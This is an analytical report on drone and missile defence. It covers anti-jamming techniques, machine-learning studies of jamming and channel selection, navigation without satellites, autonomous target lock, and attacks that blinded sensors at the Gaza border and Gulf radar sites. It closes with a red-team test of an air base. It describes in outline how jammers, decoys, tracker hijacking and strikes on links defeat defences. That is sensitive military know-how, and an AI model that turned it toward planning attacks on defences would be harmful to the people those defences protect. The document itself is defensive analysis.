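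An antenna made of several elements can suppress signals from particular directions. Suppose two elements are half a wavelength apart. A signal that arrives along the line between them reaches the second element half a cycle late, so the two copies cancel when the receiver adds them. A signal from directly above reaches both elements at once, so the copies reinforce each other. The receiver can point the blind spot at a jammer by adjusting the delay it applies to each element's signal. An array can generally suppress one direction fewer than it has elements, so several jammers can overwhelm a small array. Arrays also can't separate a jammer from a wanted transmitter in the same direction.

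The gains from spreading and from the antenna multiply. If each weakens the jamming 100-fold, together they weaken it 10,000-fold, and a jammer of equal power has to be 100 times closer to have the same effect. The jammer in the satellite example would still be 100 times as strong as the signal.

### What machine learning adds

Software that recognises jamming can switch a radio to another channel or stop a navigation system from relying on satellites. For *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) recorded interference with satellite signals beside German highways and in indoor test halls. A neural network trained and tested on the same highway data was right 99.9 percent of the time. Its performance dropped sharply on data from other places, and training on indoor recordings was no use for recognising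 interference on the highway. Training on all the recordings together gave an accuracy of about 91 percent.

Even the 99.9 percent score is less impressive than it sounds. Interference was rare in the highway data, so software that always reported "no jamming" would also have scored well. Better training data is hard to collect because the law forbids jamming satellite signals. A base would need recordings from its own site, and perhaps special permission to make them.

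Learning can also help a radio choose channels. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, simulated a radio with ten channels. Against jammers that followed fixed patterns, pseudo-random hopping achieved about 65 percent of full throughput, while a standard learning method reached 97 percent because it could learn the pattern and avoid the jammed channels.

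The advantage shrank when the jammer could also learn. This jammer could block three neighbouring channels at once, while a second one swept across the whole band. The researchers' learning method achieved about 95 percent of full throughput when the learning jammer's policy stayed fixed, but 70 percent when the jammer updated its policy as often as the radio did. In the main comparison with other methods, the jammer updated only a tenth as often, which favoured the radio. The design also needs a separate control link to tell the transmitter which channel to use, and an enemy could jam that link too.

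Hopping randomly between channels can't exploit a predictable jammer, but it guarantees that a minimum share of hops will get through on average. A jammer that can cover three of ten channels, and can neither predict nor follow the hops, will block 30 percent of them however long it learns.

*Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) describes a simulated radio that seems both to avoid jamming and to be hard to predict. The radio had 16 channels and faced a jammer that predicted each hop from the previous one. It avoided the jammer 96 to 97 percent of the time and used all the channels almost equally. The researchers take this equal use as a sign that the radio had become unpredictable, but a radio that went through the channels in a fixed order would also use them equally.

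The success rates the researchers report during training imply about 42 jammed transmissions in the first 600 and two in the next 800. A radio that hopped at random would expect about 50 in those 800, because the jammer would pick the same channel one time in 16. The radio had probably learned to predict this particular jammer. A jammer with a longer memory might learn to predict the radio, but they acknowledge that they didn't test one.

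They also conclude that predictability matters more than jamming power, because more than doubling the power lowered the transmission success rate by only one percentage point. But they counted a transmission as successful whenever the jammer picked a different channel, so power could hardly affect the result. They say the radio needs no shared keys or synchronisation, but without either, the receiver would not know which channel to listen to.

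Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies trained against jammers that ignore the radio's behaviour fail once a jammer adapts. Their simulated radio learned to transmit at power too low for the jammer to detect. With two channels, it achieved about twice the throughput of a radio that kept its power fixed and changed channels periodically. The jammer reacted to the radio by fixed rules, so the simulation didn't test the radio against a jammer that learns.

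Most of the evidence for learned channel selection comes from simulations. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simulated drones that learned to choose channels together did better than drones following two simple rules. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) used real hardware, but only three radios in a testbed. Until learned channel selection has beaten adaptive jammers in the field, it makes more sense as an addition to keyed random hopping than as a replacement.

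### Finding the way without satellites

A drone that loses satellite signals can estimate its position from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get position. Small errors add up too. If a sensor reads too high by a constant b, the position error after time t is

½ b t².

A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. This may be tolerable for a short interception but not for a long patrol. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses recordings from a survey aircraft near Ottawa. The aircraft's high-grade inertial system was between 92 and 2,203 metres off at the start of the test periods.

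Drones can correct this drift by comparing measurements of their surroundings with a map. Magnetic navigation uses small variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the rocks below. It works in the dark and in cloud, gives off no signal and is very hard to jam. Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) tested a system made by their employer, the Australian company Q-CTRL, and report the results in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*. They flew it more than 6,700 km in a light aircraft, and the best final positioning error was 22 metres. The system was consistently at least 11 times as accurate as a high-grade inertial system in the air, and about seven times as accurate in a van.

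These figures come from the manufacturer, but the trials took place in real conditions and used satellite positions only to check the results. The largest advantage, 46-fold, came with sensors mounted outside the aircraft, away from its magnetic interference. That interference can be 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the magnetic variations used for navigation, so a small interceptor with its motors close to the sensor might do worse.

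The map must also be accurate, because the magnetic variations are typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres. For the Ottawa flights, a good map had an error of about 3 nanotesla, while one made by filling the gaps between survey lines was off by about 20, enough to hide the weaker variations.

Other systems navigate by matching the shape of the ground to a map. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that does this using the heights of terrain, trees and buildings. On three flights of a few hundred metres each, its average error was 5, 13 and 10 metres, compared with 8, 36 and 31 metres when estimating movement alone. On the second flight, the researchers deliberately gave the drone a starting position that was 32 metres off, and it recovered. The drone flew at about walking pace, so the results may not apply to a fast interceptor.

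A drone can also locate itself by matching its camera image to satellite pictures, or to the outlines of buildings, as in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026). When reporting accuracy for image matching, *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) counts an error below 25 metres as a success and leaves errors above 50 metres out of the average. A system that is usually accurate but sometimes lost can therefore have a low average error, so the success rate matters as much as the average.

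All of these errors are too large for an interceptor to hit a drone by navigation alone. Map matching can bring the interceptor to the right area, but it still has to detect its target.

### Finishing the task without a link

Many Ukrainian drones now have a function called target lock, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that relies largely on an analyst from a drone regiment. The operator finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then follows the target from one camera frame to the next and corrects the course until impact, even if the drone loses its link to the operator.

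Jamming matters most in the last few seconds before an interceptor reaches its target. Suppose the interceptor is approaching at 150 metres per second and loses its link 300 metres away. If the target drifts sideways at 10 metres per second, it will have moved 20 metres by the time the interceptor arrives. The interceptor would miss if it flew straight on, but it could correct its course if its onboard sensors were still tracking the target.

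Russia's jet-powered attack drones make this more important. They can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. The article also reports that a new interceptor, the Sting S, has shot down its first jet drones. On 8 December 2026, Ukraine said that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 head-on, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). *ウクライナでＡＩ搭載迎撃用無人機が露軍ジェット式無人機を初めて正面迎撃* (2026), from Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, describes this as a first for the country. In a head-on approach the two drones' speeds add up, which leaves very little time to steer by hand. But it is hard to judge reliability from a single hit without knowing the number of misses.

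Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026. The defence ministry credited new air-defence systems and improvements to proven ones. These overall figures are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of onboard guidance.

*Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that figure for jet drones on 27 September. Three days later, the Ukrainian air force said its defences had shot down or jammed 84 percent, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In October, some units reported about 80 percent, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). The rate is unlikely to have risen from 55 to 84 percent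 in three days, and the figures probably cover different periods or count different things. For example, the air force's figure includes jammed drones, which no interceptor had to hit.

All of these figures come from one side in a war, and none separates interceptors with onboard guidance from those without it. A useful comparison would involve flying the same type of interceptor against similar targets, switching target lock on for a random half of the flights, and counting every launch. *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that in September a Ukrainian military spokesperson said tests of interceptors against jet drones had gone well, but that Ukraine still had to produce the interceptors in large numbers. A rising interception rate may therefore partly reflect how many interceptors Ukraine has.

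Automated drones and interceptors still depend on people for the most important tasks. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology that automates up to 95 percent of the interception cycle, with the operator only choosing the target. That figure doesn't measure how often interceptions succeed. The Latvian interceptor Blaze can detect and track targets by itself, but a person decides whether to attack. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still fly Ukraine's drones by hand until the final approach.

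One reason to have a person choose the target is that AI might mistake a civilian for one, according to РБК-Україна. Even a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target relied on a map drawn by a person (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

A link can also fail without jamming. Ukraine's Hornet attack drone communicates through the American satellite service Starlink, and the drone regiment's analyst says it can lose the signal in sharp turns or steep dives. Euronews reports that restrictions on US satellite services in 2026 showed how much Ukraine depends on them. Target lock helps in the final seconds, but an interceptor that loses its link before the operator marks a target may have nothing to lock on to.

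### Fibre-optic control

Fibre-optic control avoids jamming without any AI. As the drone flies, it unwinds a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video as pulses of light. The enemy has no radio link to jam or trace back to the pilot. If satellite signals fail, the pilot can navigate using the video. Both Russian and Ukrainian forces fly fibre-optic attack drones. The pilot can still call off the drone at the last moment, unlike one that is finishing its task by itself.

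The drawbacks of controlling a drone through an optical fibre are mostly mechanical. A longer flight needs a heavier spool, which leaves less room for batteries and explosives. The fibre can snag on trees or snap, and an enemy who finds it may be able to follow it back to the launch site. Interceptors have to climb quickly and turn sharply, so their fibre has to unwind fast without breaking. Fibre control therefore seems better suited to attacking slow or stationary targets than to chasing a jet drone.

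Fibre-optic control doesn't reduce the need for pilots. Autonomous functions let one operator control several drones at once, according to a representative of the drone maker Frontline Robotics cited by 24 Канал, which would help during a large raid. A drone can also use both methods, with target lock taking over if the fibre breaks.

### What can go wrong with cameras and maps

Target lock, image matching and fibre-optic control all rely on cameras. Fog or low cloud can defeat all three at once, so they are poor backups for one another. Muradoğlu and colleagues add that camera navigation fails over featureless areas such as oceans and deserts. Infrared cameras help at night but work poorly in thick cloud.

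An enemy can also use decoys. Tracking software may jump from the target to a flare, a bird or another interceptor that crosses the picture, and nobody can correct it once the link has gone. Li and colleagues describe an attack called Tracker Hijacking, which alters only a few video frames but makes the software lose track of objects for much longer. They tested it digitally on recorded road scenes, so their results do not show how easily an enemy could do the same to an interceptor in flight.

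Electronic attack can also disrupt map-matching systems. РБК-Україна reports that Ukrainian equipment disorients Russian cruise missiles by interfering with their optical navigation and their radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The article presents this as a Ukrainian success, but Ukraine's own drones could be vulnerable to the same methods.

Maps go out of date, especially in a war. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) note in *SASGeo* that matching images to a map is sensitive to season, light, viewpoint and the map's age. They propose matching longer-lasting features such as roads, rivers and the arrangement of buildings. In 220 artificial trials, methods that used the layout of these features picked the right location about 95 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a cruder summary of the scene. They have not yet tested the system in flight.

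Destroyed buildings cause problems even for software that can handle changes in season and light, because the landmarks are missing. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) points out that a drone that miscalculates its position can plan a good route from that position, fly it and end up in the wrong place without detecting any error. The navigation software must therefore be able to reject a poor match and report that the drone is lost. Trukhina and Vashkelis list this among the harder tests still to be done.

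## What happens when an enemy destroys the sensors?

A destroyed sensor stays out of action until someone replaces it, whereas jamming ends when the jammer moves away or loses power. In two recent attacks, on the Gaza border in October 2023 and in the Gulf from February 2026, the attackers deliberately tried to blind the defenders. The attacks tested how the defenders had arranged their sensors, links and control rooms more than they tested any AI, but an AI system depends on the same equipment.

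### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

In 2021 Israel finished a roughly $1.1 billion upgrade of its 40-mile barrier around Gaza. According to the NZ Herald, the barrier had a fence up to six metres high, night-vision cameras and sensors to detect digging, and concrete towers replaced manned guard posts.

Only part of this system was automated. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a joint investigation with The Washington Post, explains that sensors sent data to monitoring centres inside Israel and raised an alert when someone approached. Soldiers there watched the screens, decided whether there was a threat, and could remotely fire machine guns mounted on the towers. Israeli officials had also promised robots and autonomous systems. But one senior official told the Israeli broadcaster N12 that the border "wasn't smart or lethal", and an officer said two robots patrolled it only when journalists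 came, according to The Jerusalem Post.

At about 6:30 a.m. the Palestinian militant group Hamas began firing thousands of rockets, and its fighters broke through the fence in around 30 places. In a stage of the attack that Hamas calls "the blinding plan" in its videos, small drones dropped explosives on observation towers and remote-controlled guns while snipers shot at cameras. The Middle East Institute cites reports that drones also hit the generators of communications towers, and that Hamas jammed communications from the army's southern Gaza headquarters. Losing a generator or a link can cut off a control room's video even if every camera still works. The army denied that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*.

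Accounts differ on how much the drones achieved. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, argues that they were central to the assault. Hamas filmed itself attacking five Israeli defence posts, and used drones against four of them. According to a broadcaster's account of an army inquiry, summarised by Israel National News, drones disabled observation systems. But Ilnai (2025), in *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas*, quotes a source who said that Hamas's "suicide drones" caused no significant damage to the border defences.

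These accounts may be compatible, because Ilnai's source mentioned only suicide drones, which crash into their targets, while the drones in the videos dropped explosives and flew away. Hamas claims to have launched about 35 suicide drones, but Page found no independent evidence that it did.

The evidence for the other drones comes largely from videos published by Hamas, which had little reason to show its misses. PBS verified attacks on at least two of the gun towers marked on a captured map, but could not judge the damage from the footage. The published accounts do not show how many cameras and guns stopped working, or how many of them were lost to drones, snipers, power failures or broken links.

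The defenders lost their view of the border in stages. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* describes an army investigation of the Nahal Oz base, where lookouts reported the first fighters at 6:31, an explosion at the fence at 6:33 and another breach at 6:38. At 6:42 their commander gave all forces a full description of enemy and Israeli positions. The lookouts also tried to call for mortar fire from a nearby outpost, but communication problems and fighting there prevented it. A soldier at another base, Kissufim, recalled that gunmen shot at the cameras until the lookouts could no longer see the border.

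At Nahal Oz, the warning arrived but too few people could act on it, a problem that more robust cameras would not have solved. One sentry was guarding the base, which had about half its weekday number of soldiers.

The surveillance system also had weaknesses before the attack. PBS found that three of seven camera balloons were out of service, while an army inquiry found that two of the five balloons in the region were not working, according to Israel National News. The same inquiry criticised the location of the Nahal Oz operations room, which the enemy could see. Dany Tirza, who once ran the military's fence administration, told PBS that command of the whole area depended on a single control system, which Hamas cut. Helicopter crews then had nobody on the ground to tell them where each side's forces were.

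An exercise might have exposed some of this. Langotsky, a former adviser on tunnel warfare, said he had proposed that someone play Hamas and work out how to breach the barrier. He thinks nobody ever ran the exercise. A brigade drill four months before the attack included a raid on a neighbouring outpost and a drone attack on troops, but not an attack on the Nahal Oz base. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a later review found that the army had not fully addressed signs that Hamas was getting better at launching explosive drones at observation systems.

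The Defence Ministry replied to N12 that the sensors gave early warning and that the fence met its requirements, which were to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives. The timeline at Nahal Oz supports the claim about warning. But a system that meets its requirements can still fail against an attack they don't cover.

### Iran's strikes on radars in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at more than a dozen countries. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, written in the second week of the war, examined the early claims of radar losses. The table combines its findings with the two losses the Mitchell Institute reported later.

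| Place | Radar | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, Jordan | AN/TPY-2 | Satellite images showed damage, and the Mitchell Institute lists the radar as destroyed |
| Victory Base, Iraq | Sentinel | The Mitchell Institute reports that a drone destroyed it on 24 March |
| Qatar | AN/FPS-132 | Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of its three faces |
| Al Ruwais and Al Sader, UAE | AN/TPY-2 | Satellite images suggested attacks on both sites, but the damage to the radars was unclear |
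| Near Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia | AN/TPY-2 | Images showed a charred radar tent, but the state of the radar was unclear |
| Bahrain | AN/TPS-59, according to early claims | Later images pointed to satellite communications terminals instead |

The Pentagon's inspector general published a first review of the war in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. watchdog reports weapons shortfalls, damage from Iran war* (2026), the review found that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings and other structures at US bases in eight countries, and dozens of aircraft and drones. The review itself, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), puts equipment losses at $3.7 billion, excluding infrastructure repairs. These totals combine radars with other losses, so they cannot be used to resolve the unclear cases in the table.

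Large radars are easy to find and hard to protect. Most stay in one place, so an enemy can aim at map coordinates. Heavy armour would block their radio waves, and TWZ warns that even a grenade-sized explosive can put one out of action for a long time. They are also hard to replace. Manufacturers have made only 16 AN/TPY-2 radars for all customers, at roughly $250–300 million each.

Some radars probably could not detect the drones that hit them. Cicurel (2026) argues in *The Eroding Shield*, a report for the US think tank JINSA, that radars built to watch high altitudes cannot reliably detect low-flying Shahed drones. He counts seven US military sites where Iran damaged radars or communications equipment, so the number of radars lost could be different.

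### What the interception rates can show

Despite these losses, US, Israeli and Arab defences intercepted over 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones in the first weeks, according to Cicurel. But in the UAE, the reported share that got through rose from about 5 percent before 10 March to 25 percent on 10 March, the last day with full figures. A high overall interception rate can hide such a change. If 5 percent of the first 5,000 projectiles get through and 25 percent of the next 200 do, the overall share that gets through is only 5.8 percent.

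Losing radars plausibly made the defence worse. Later detection leaves less time to respond, and less accurate tracking may force crews to fire more interceptors at each target. But one day is too short to establish a trend, and other conditions were also changing.

One was the supply of interceptors. Cicurel estimates that by late March the UAE may have used about 75 percent of its Patriot missiles, and a crew running short of interceptors may let some projectiles through on purpose. But US and Israeli strikes should have made interception easier, because they helped reduce Iran's ballistic missile launches from over 430 on the first day to fewer than 30 a day in the second week.

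The mix of weapons in an attack also affects how many get through. Suppose a defence lets through 3 percent of one type and 20 percent of another. If the harder type makes up 10 percent of an attack, 4.7 percent of all projectiles get through. If it makes up 70 percent, 14.9 percent get through, although the defence stops each type at the same rate as before.

The share of ballistic missiles fired at Israel that hit populated areas also jumped, from about 3 percent in the first two weeks to an average of about 27 percent from 13 to 22 March. Cicurel attributes this largely to cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and to Israel's decision not to intercept all of them, rather than to radar losses.

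He also argues that drones evade interception more often than ballistic missiles, and counts over 180 drone hits compared with over 90 missile hits. But Iran had launched about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles. That works out at about 4.8 hits per 100 drones and 5.8 per 100 missiles, so the larger number of drone hits may simply reflect the larger number of drones. (Hits are an imperfect measure, because a projectile can get through and land in an empty field.)

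To isolate the effect of losing a radar, an analyst would need to compare attacks by the same type of projectile before and after the loss, both at places that relied on the radar and at places that did not. The most useful measurements would be warning time, tracking accuracy and the number of interceptors fired per target. Governments have good reasons to keep all three secret during a war.

### Ukraine's networks of microphones

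A defender with a few large radars loses a lot of coverage with each one, while a defender with thousands of cheap sensors can afford to lose many. Ukraine has two networks of microphones that listen for drones and missiles, called Sky Fortress and Zvook ("sound"). Dahlgren, Bazylczyk and Karako (2025), in *Mesh Sensing for Air and Missile Defense*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, give these figures, which date mostly from 2024:

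| | Sky Fortress | Zvook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sensors | 9,500–12,500 | 270 |
| Cost per sensor | Roughly $500 | About $500 |
| Range | 2 km | 5 km for drones, 7 km for cruise missiles |
| Reported detection rate | Not given | 98.4% |

Acoustic systems that use machine learning usually convert each short recording into a spectrum, which shows how loud the sound is at each pitch. A drone's engine and propeller produce a characteristic pattern of tones, and a neural network trained on labelled recordings learns to distinguish it from the pattern of a missile or a tractor. Zvook's developers keep training their model on new threat sounds. Russia has tried to alter or muffle its drones' engines, but with little effect, according to Dahlgren and colleagues.

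The networks can narrow a target's direction to a sector of about five degrees, which is about 440 metres wide at a distance of 5 km. The software can estimate the target's position from where the sectors of two or more microphones cross, and its course from successive positions.

Sound is slow, which limits the accuracy of acoustic sensors. It takes about 15 seconds to travel 5 km, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers about 740 metres in that time. A cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second covers about 5 km while its sound travels 7 km, so the warning may come when the missile is almost overhead. Software can correct for the delay if it has the target's course and speed, but the result is still too rough to guide an interceptor all the way to the target. Acoustic sensors are mainly useful for showing gun crews where to look and radar operators when to switch on their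 radars, which are harder for an enemy to find if they transmit for only a few minutes.

The 98.4 percent detection rate should be treated with caution. Dahlgren and colleagues describe it as a reported figure, and the sources they cite for it include an article in The Economist. They compare it with earlier acoustic systems that detected as few as 76 percent of targets, but they give no false-alarm rate. If each of 10,000 microphones produced one false alarm a week, for example from a motorcycle, the network would produce about 1,400 a day. Requiring several neighbouring microphones to detect the same sound in a plausible order would remove many of these, but might also cause the network to miss some drones.

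They also report that the networks helped defeat 80 of 84 drones in one attack, citing the US general James Hecker and Zvook's own website. This is a good result for the air defence as a whole, but it does not show how many drones Ukraine would have stopped without the microphones.

The claim that Sky Fortress covers 80 percent of Ukraine is hard to reconcile with the range of its microphones. A microphone with a range of 2 km covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so 12,500 of them cover at most 157,000 square kilometres, or about a quarter of the country. The 80 percent must refer to a looser kind of coverage, in which a drone passes near some microphones but is out of earshot for much of its flight. That may be enough, because a line of 25 microphones spaced 4 km apart can monitor a 100-km stretch of border, and several such lines can track a drone inland.

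Several lines of microphones also tolerate scattered damage well, because a drone that passes a broken microphone still has to cross the other lines. But a common-cause failure, such as a regional power cut, could disable them all.

An AN/TPY-2 radar costs at least as much as 500,000 of these microphones, but the microphones cannot replace it because they cannot hear the high-altitude ballistic missiles it tracks. They are better suited to detecting the low-flying drones that large radars tend to miss.

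### A simulated sensor network for Poland

Dahlgren and colleagues also simulated a network of infrared cameras in Poland. Like microphones, these cameras are passive sensors. Funding came from the Sierra Nevada Corporation, a US defence contractor, and from CSIS's general budget.

The number of cameras needed depends heavily on how high the target flies, because the Earth's curvature hides low objects. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a sensor at height h₁ can see a target at height h₂ is about

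3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

with both heights in metres. A sensor on a 5-metre mast can see a cruise missile flying at 250 metres from up to 64 km away. From a balloon at 5,000 metres, the distance is 309 km.

The researchers used a terrain map to work out what a camera at each location could see. A genetic algorithm then searched for the fewest cameras that could cover 99.5 percent of the country by repeatedly testing layouts, keeping the best and varying them. Because air near the horizon absorbs and scatters infrared light, the researchers also tested cameras that could see only above a minimum angle.

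| Target's altitude | Lowest usable viewing angle | Cameras needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km (hypersonic or ballistic missile) | Horizon | 1 |
| 20 km | 5° | 4 |
| 20 km | 10° | 14 |
| 2 km (aircraft) | Horizon | 9 |
| 200 m (drone) | Horizon | 396 |

They then added the 14-camera network to a simulated defence with a Patriot battery and an Aegis Ashore missile-defence site. The attack consisted of 20 ballistic missiles and four hypersonic gliders. With the cameras, the defence made five more interceptions, an increase of 26 percent, and engaged one glider 3 minutes and 44 seconds earlier. These figures imply that interceptions rose from 19 to 24, which would be all the weapons in the attack.

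A perfect score suggests that the scenario was not very demanding. The simulation assumed that each camera could locate a missile in three dimensions, accurately enough to guide an interception. A camera normally measures only direction. To measure distance as well, it would need either a laser rangefinder, which emits light and so is not purely passive, or a second camera watching the same target, which could raise the number of cameras to 28.

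The researchers also added the cameras to a defence whose radars were working, so their comparison shows the value of extra sensors, but not how well the network would work if an enemy had destroyed the radars or some of the cameras. They simulated only an attack by high-flying missiles. For drones, they instead calculated how many cameras would have a clear line of sight, but those cameras may still fail to detect a small drone tens of kilometres away.

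Weather is the most serious limit. Clouds and haze can cut a camera's range by several orders of magnitude, so a network that covers Poland on a clear night may detect very little under low cloud. Dahlgren and colleagues therefore recommend combining the cameras with radars, microphones and passive radar, which detects aircraft from the television or other broadcast signals they reflect. Passive radar works in cloud but depends on someone else's transmitters, which an enemy could also destroy.

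Hundreds of scattered cameras also need power. If they all rely on the civilian grid, an attack on the grid can shut them down, so each site needs its own batteries, solar panels, generator or fuel cell. In the simulation, the network sent more messages than the ordinary defence, and its traffic peaked higher. Processing images at the camera and sending only the tracks would reduce the traffic. Most of Poland is within a kilometre of a road, which makes maintenance practical, but posting soldiers at every site would be difficult.

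Germany developed an infrared sensor called ABF from 1997 to 2003. It combined wide-angle cameras, a sharper camera to confirm each detection, and a laser rangefinder. In tests that began in 1999, it tracked drones, aircraft and helicopters, and it could detect targets up to 20 km away, depending on the target and the weather. This supports the idea that such a sensor can work, but the tests covered only one sensor on a test range.

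### Dispersal, mobility, decoys and satellites

A defender can also make sensors harder to destroy, and each way of doing so works against a different kind of attack.

| Measure | Protects mainly against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | One strike that destroys several sensors | Needs more guards, power supplies and links |
| Mobility | Weapons aimed at coordinates that the enemy learned earlier | Does not stop weapons that home in on a live signal |
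| Decoys | An enemy who picks targets from images or signals | Fails if the enemy can tell them apart or hit them all |
| Satellites | Attacks on ground radars | Depend on ground terminals and may miss small drones |

During the war with Iran, US commanders dispersed their forces, often to new bases, to make them less vulnerable, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. Dispersal works best when each site can do something useful alone. If one radar's antenna, generator and control cabin were spread over three sites, an enemy could stop the radar by destroying any one of them.

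Mobility protects a sensor only if it moves before the enemy can find and strike it. Suppose an enemy needs three hours to turn a satellite photograph into an attack. If a radar stays in each place for 12 hours and the enemy photographs it at a random moment during a stay, there is a 75 percent chance that it will still be there when the weapon arrives. If it stays for four hours, the chance is 25 percent. But if each move puts the radar out of action for an hour, it is unavailable for a fifth of the time with four-hour stays, compared with a thirteenth with 12-hour stays.

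The AN/TPY-2 travels on a trailer, but TWZ notes that crews cannot relocate it very quickly. Aircraft avoid this problem because they can watch while they move. Cicurel recommends more airborne radars, which can also detect low-flying drones from above. He reports that the US Navy was sending at least five E-2D radar aircraft to the region. These aircraft need runways, fuel and crews, so the enemy may attack their base instead.

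Decoys make the enemy waste weapons. If a base has one real radar and four convincing decoys, and two drones get through and hit different targets, the radar has a 60 percent chance of surviving. If five get through and do the same, it has no chance. The false report from Bahrain shows how easily observers can mistake one kind of equipment for another, since satellite terminals and radars often sit under similar domes. But a decoy that only looks like a radar will not fool an enemy who listens for radar signals. It has to transmit like a radar, or the real radar has to stay silent.

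A Shahed drone cannot reach a satellite, and hills and the horizon do not block a satellite's view. The United States has long used satellites to detect the heat of missile launches, but according to TWZ, these older satellites do not track a missile throughout its flight. Newer satellites should do more of this tracking, though they compensate better for the loss of an AN/TPY-2 than for the loss of a small radar that watches for drones.

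Defenders can also put guns or short-range missiles around a sensor. Taiwan protects a large early-warning radar with a rapid-firing naval gun, among other weapons. TWZ warns that an enemy can calculate how many drones and missiles would overwhelm a fixed defence like this, so such weapons work better alongside decoys or movement.

### Losing the links and the data centres

An undamaged sensor is of little use to anyone else if it has lost its communications link. Iran's targets included satellite dishes and the communications that connect radars to interceptor batteries. On the Gaza border, Hamas attacked communications towers as well as cameras. For an AI-based system, the computers that run the models are another target. If 10,000 microphones send their recordings to one data centre, a strike on that building could put all of them out of use.

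One remedy is to classify sounds at the microphone. Streaming audio of moderate quality takes about 256,000 bits per second from each microphone, or 2.6 billion from all 10,000. An alert with the time, direction and probable type of drone might take only 800 bits, and the microphone sends it only when it detects something. The alert can travel over a slow backup radio, and nearby gun crews can receive it directly if the data centre is gone. But each microphone needs a more capable processor, and engineers have to update thousands of devices when the enemy introduces a new engine.

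The defender can also run the same software in two or more data centres far apart, each with a current copy of the data. This protects against a missile, a fire or a local power cut, but not against a failure that affects several centres at once, such as a faulty update or a break in a shared cable. Some early Sky Fortress sensors were smartphones on mobile-phone towers, which made them cheap to connect but possibly dependent on the towers' power and network.

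Each interceptor battery should therefore be able to fight with its own sensors when it loses contact. Its crew will see less and, without shared tracks, may find it harder to recognise friendly aircraft. Kuwaiti defences shot down three US fighters on 1 March even with the regional network in place. The crew also needs to know when the shared picture is out of date. If a link fails without warning and the last tracks stay on the screen, a drone may still appear to be 10 km away three minutes later, when at 50 metres per second it could have flown 9 km towards the base.

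## What can red-teaming show, and what does it miss?

A red team plays the adversary to find weaknesses. In the exercise proposed for the Gaza border, for example, someone would have played Hamas and tried to breach the barrier. A red team can attack a single model, a whole base or anything in between. The value of the result depends on how much of the system the team attacked, what it was allowed to do, and whether it tried again after the repairs.

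### A test from start to finish

Suppose a red team tests the drone defences of an air base that has a radar, cameras, microphones and interceptors. The testers start by writing down the adversary's goal, which is to get a small drone to the fuel depot, and what the adversary knows. The adversary has a copy of the base's camera and detection software and knows where the radar is, but has no access to the network. The testers also set a budget and a preparation time, because few defences would survive an attacker with unlimited money and time.

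The team then flies 40 ordinary drones at the base to get a baseline, and the defenders stop 36. Next it attacks each stage separately, and finally all of them together. It mixes in more ordinary flights so that the crew can't tell when an attack is coming. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stage attacked | Attack | Effect on that stage | Flights stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
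| None | | | 36 of 40 |
| Sensors | Jam the radar | Radar range falls by a third | 34 of 40 |
| Detection and tracking | Put markings on the drone | Camera misses it in 60% of frames, up from 10% | 35 of 40 |
| Decision | Send decoy drones ahead | Alerts rise from 2 to 20 an hour | 28 of 40 |
| Response | Jam the interceptors' radio link | A quarter of interceptors lose contact | 31 of 40 |
| All four | | | 17 of 40 |

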